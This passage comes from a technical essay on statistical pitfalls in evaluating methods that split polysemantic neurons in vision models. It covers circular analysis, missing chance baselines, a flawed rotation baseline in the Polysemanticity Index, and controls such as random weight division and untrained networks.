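In their search for polysemantic neurons, however, they clustered each neuron's top images by CLIP embedding, then used CLIP distances to measure how far apart the clusters were. Neuroscientists call this reuse of data circular analysis, or double dipping. In the classic case, researchers select the parts of a brain scan that responded most to a stimulus, then use the same scan to measure how strongly those parts respond. The selection favours places where random noise happened to raise the response, so the measured response is too high.

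The full results of Bağcı and colleagues' control experiments show how misleading a shared criterion can be. Clustering the activations of the layer under study builds the parts in the same space that the coherence score uses. The last column ranks the five methods by the verdicts of vision-language models:

| How the parts were made | Coherence score | Simulation score | Rank by vision-language models |
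|---|---|---|---|
| Random division of the weights | 35.7 | 13.4 | 4 |
| Clustering activations with HDBSCAN | 80.1 | 25.7 | 3 |
| Clustering activations with k-means | 78.6 | 27.3 | 5 |
| DUNE with k-means | 52.7 | 35.6 | 2 |
| DUNE with HDBSCAN (the standard version) | 64.9 | 34.1 | 1 |

The parts from k-means clustering of activations scored more than twice as high on coherence as the random parts, but the vision-language models ranked them lower. All these coherence scores came from validation images, so holding out images did not reveal the problem, which showed up only under a different criterion.

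DUNE's settings may raise a milder version of this problem. Bağcı and colleagues tried eight variations on the standard clustering settings. Of the nine versions, the standard one had the highest coherence score (62.7) and the lowest simulation score (28.6), while one variation scored 54.2 on coherence and 39.2 on simulation. They say they chose one of the standard settings, the minimum cluster size, for cluster quality. If they judged quality by the coherence score, the simulation score is the fairer measure of the method. DUNE's simulation score is still far better than that of random division with any of these settings.

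### One group cut into pieces

Some scores suggest separate groups where there is only one. If points are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and split at the middle, two points from the same half are 1/6 apart on average, and two points from different halves are 1/2 apart. By the usual reading of within-group and between-group distances, this is a clear separation, although the middle is no different from any other place to cut. Dividing the points at random would make both averages 1/3.

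Cutting the same points into more equal pieces gives:

| Number of pieces | Average distance within pieces | Average distance between pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

The distance within pieces keeps falling, so this measure alone would always favour a finer split. Dreyer and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real neurons when they increased the number of clusters from two to five. Distances within clusters generally fell, and distances between clusters often fell too. They take the fall in distances between clusters as a sign that most neurons are fairly monosemantic, which fits the example.

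New data won't correct the mistake, because if we drew fresh points between 0 and 1 and assigned each to its half, the averages would again be 1/6 and 1/2. We can recognise these averages as unimpressive only if we know what a single group would score.

The effect is weaker in an embedding where points vary in many independent directions, because a cut shortens distances along only one of them. Its strength for a unit's top images has to be measured. Dreyer and colleagues' survey of ResNet-50 gives a rough guide. Clustering improved the distances for most of the 2,048 neurons, but much more for a few hundred of them. If most neurons are monosemantic, their improvement is roughly what clustering produces when the images form a single group, and the improvement for the few hundred is well above that.

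### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar tried to build a chance baseline into their Polysemanticity Index, which they used to choose channels for swapping patches. The index scores a channel on its top 50 patches. It is meant for units that haven't been split, but one could also use it to check a split, since the parts should score lower than the original unit.

The index combines three measures. The silhouette compares a patch's average distance to the rest of its own cluster, *a*, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, *b*:

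silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A patch's silhouette score is 1 if the clusters are perfectly tight and separate, and about 0 if the patch lies halfway between two clusters. Gupta and Kumar average the score over the patches, try two to five clusters and keep the highest average. This average should be compared with a baseline, because even evenly spread points, which form no separate clusters, average 0.63 when cut at the middle.

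The next measure is agreement between the clusters and the class labels of the images. They calculate it as normalised mutual information:

agreement = 2 × (information shared by clusters and classes) / (entropy of clusters + entropy of classes)

Agreement is 1 if each cluster matches one class exactly, and 0 if clusters and classes are unrelated in the sample. This measure also needs correcting for chance. If all 50 patches come from different classes and each of the two clusters has 25 patches, the shared information is 1 bit no matter which patches go in which cluster, so the agreement is always 2 × 1 / (1 + 5.64) = 0.30.

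The third measure uses CLIP's text encoder. Gupta and Kumar average the embeddings in each cluster and compare the result with 1,602 text prompts, made from 200 class names and 67 general concepts in six phrasings each. They subtract the second-highest similarity from the highest to measure how clearly the cluster matches one description, then average this gap over the clusters. They call the result distinctness, but the formula never compares one cluster with another, so two clusters that both clearly match "dog" would score as well as a dog cluster and a car cluster. If the two best prompts are phrasings of the same concept, the gap will be small even for a cluster with an obvious name.

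To calibrate each measure, they calculate it on 20 randomised versions of the data, subtract the average of those 20 values and divide by their standard deviation. This gives a number *z*, which they convert to a scale from 0 to 1:

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A result at chance has a *z* of 0 and a calibrated score of 0.5. The index is the product of the three calibrated scores, so a channel at chance on all three gets 0.125, and one two standard deviations above chance on all three gets 0.68.

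The random baseline for agreement with classes shuffles the cluster labels among the patches. This works well. In the example with 50 different classes, every shuffle also gives 0.30, so the calibrated score is 0.5, as it should be. The baseline for distinctness either matches the clusters against text from an unrelated domain or shuffles the text embeddings. The baseline for the silhouette rotates the embeddings, but it has a serious flaw.

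### A baseline that keeps the clusters

A rotation turns all the points together, so it can't change how far apart they are. Let *R* be a rotation and *x* and *y* two embeddings. Since *R*ᵀ*R* is the identity,

|*Rx* − *Ry*|² = (*x* − *y*)ᵀ*R*ᵀ*R*(*x* − *y*) = |*x* − *y*|²

The silhouette depends only on the distances between points, which the rotation preserves. The baseline therefore equals the real score whether the points form two tight clusters or a single even spread, and *z* should be close to zero for every channel, polysemantic or not.

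Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that rotations preserve distances, but later describe them as destroying the geometric structure. They report how well each score distinguishes real channels from randomised ones, as the chance that a random real channel scores higher than a random randomised one:

| Score | Last block | Block before it |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette alone | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Agreement with classes alone | 0.934 | 0.890 |
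| Distinctness alone | 0.874 | 0.820 |
| Whole index | 0.987 | 0.940 |

(Their text gives 0.599 for the whole index in the last block. This is probably an error, since their introduction also gives a figure of about 0.99.)

The silhouette should have been near 0.5 in this table, but its result was near-perfect. The code may have randomised the data in some other way, such as rotating every embedding separately, which would break up the clusters. Or the calibration may have magnified tiny differences, since k-means begins from random starting points and its results can vary slightly between runs. If the real silhouette were 0.200 and the rotated versions averaged 0.199 with a standard deviation of 0.0005, *z* would be 2 and the calibrated score 0.88, so a difference of 0.001 would look like strong evidence of clusters.

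A better baseline would draw 50 points from a single Gaussian with the same covariance as the real embeddings. A silhouette score higher than such samples produce would be evidence of more than one group.

Even with that baseline, the table would compare real channels only with randomised data, so it wouldn't show whether polysemantic channels score differently from monosemantic ones. Gupta and Kumar's example of a fairly monosemantic channel responds to dog faces, and its patches still form minor clusters by pose and viewpoint. If every real channel scores above chance, we can't use the score to decide which ones to split.

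The ranking of channels is also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar recalculated distinctness for 200 channels with a different CLIP text encoder, the rank correlation with the original scores was only 0.21. When they varied the number of patches, the correlation with the 50-patch ranking was 0.21 for 10 patches, 0.41 for 30 and 0.42 for 40. Forty of the top 50 patches are the same in the last comparison, so 0.42 is surprisingly low. Noise from the rotation baseline may partly explain this. Gupta and Kumar call the rankings robust in the text, which these figures don't support, but they acknowledge in the caption to the same results that the rankings remain sensitive.

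The index also rose with depth, and the median channel in the last block scored higher than three quarters of the channels in the previous block. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity increases in deeper layers. But deeper units respond to larger regions of the image, so their patches are more likely to show whole objects, which CLIP and class labels describe better than they describe textures. None of the three baselines corrects for this.

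### Fairer baselines for a split

The most direct control is to divide the weights at random, using no information about concepts. In Bağcı and colleagues' experiments, this raised the simulation score slightly, from 10.5 for the original units to 12.0 with four times as many units and 13.4 with eight times as many. Perhaps 3 points of DUNE's 34.1 would therefore have come from any division into as many parts.

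Hesse and colleagues don't report results for a random division, but a simple example gives an estimate of how one would score on their measure. Suppose that clocks excite a unit through ten earlier units and cauliflowers through ten others, all contributing equally. If each connection is assigned at random to one of two parts, a part's relative activations on the two classes will differ by about 18 percentage points on average. Keeping the best of 20 random divisions raises the expected gap to about 48 points. New photographs won't reduce it, because clocks will still excite the unit through the same ten earlier units. Only a comparison with other random divisions would show that the gap can arise without any information about the concepts.

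The reported gaps of more than 120 points are well above the chance level, but that level depends on how many earlier units carry each concept. If only one unit carries each concept, a random division separates the concepts completely half the time. The baseline should therefore be calculated separately for each channel.

A second control is to apply the method to a unit with only one concept and see whether the method still splits it. K-means will, because it always returns as many groups as the user requests. HDBSCAN can return a single group, and in one run DUNE left 95 of DINOv2's 768 units whole. Checking whether those were the right units to leave whole would require units with known concepts. The units in a classifier's final layer are the obvious choice, though a class may include several kinds of content.

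Shuffling the labels tests the whole procedure, including the choice of units and the tuning. For Hesse and colleagues' method, this means shuffling the clock and cauliflower labels and repeating every step. The average contribution vectors of the two false classes would be nearly identical, so their cosine would be close to 1 and the channel should not qualify for splitting. DUNE has no labels, but one could shuffle each earlier unit's contributions among the patches. This keeps the range of each unit's contributions but destroys the combinations that the clustering is meant to detect, so any groups that remain are artefacts.

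The most demanding control is an untrained network, which has random weights and has learned no concepts. Among the challenges facing sparse autoencoders, Hesse and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. If autoencoder entries look interpretable even in an untrained network, similar interpretability scores on a trained network are weak evidence that the entries correspond to anything it learned.

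One control for a vision model is to give the network random weights, split its units and score the parts in the usual way. The scores might well be above zero, because random filters still respond differently to blue and green. One part could respond to photographs of sky and another to photographs of grass, which would be a real separation of image content but not a result of training. The difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores would show how much of the result depends on learned features. Subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder, as Klotz and colleagues do, is a weaker control because the underlying vision model is still trained.

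### Whether repeated runs agree

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE's stability with that of other methods. They ran each method three times on the same data, paired the parts from different runs to make them as similar as possible, and averaged the cosine similarities:

| Method | Similarity between runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 100 |
| DUNE | 91.7 |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 86.9 |
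| TopK sparse autoencoder | 81.2 |
| Matching-pursuit sparse autoencoder | 78.1 |
| Matryoshka sparse autoencoder | 50.8 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 13.3 |

These figures also need a chance baseline. The autoencoders have 6,144 entries, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. Among that many random directions, the best match for any given one has a cosine of about 0.13. The ordinary autoencoder's runs therefore agree no better than random directions would.

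For DUNE, the chance level is probably higher. Bağcı and colleagues pair its parts only within the same original unit, and those parts all inherit their weights from that unit. If the comparison uses the incoming weights, and two runs each split a unit into random halves, a half from one run would have a cosine of about 0.5 with a half from the other, because they would share about half of their weights. However, the score also includes a penalty when two runs split a unit into different numbers of parts, which lowers DUNE's score.

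DUNE's lead over the archetypal autoencoder is also hard to interpret. Each autoencoder run started from a new random point, while DUNE's runs varied only through small numerical differences in the clustering software. Fel and colleagues found a much wider gap between the archetypal and TopK autoencoders, so the figures also depend on the set-up. Building every method's parts from different samples of images would be a fairer test, and a harder one for DUNE.

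Stability is in any case a weak requirement. Principal component analysis gives identical results every time, and so does a half-and-half split.
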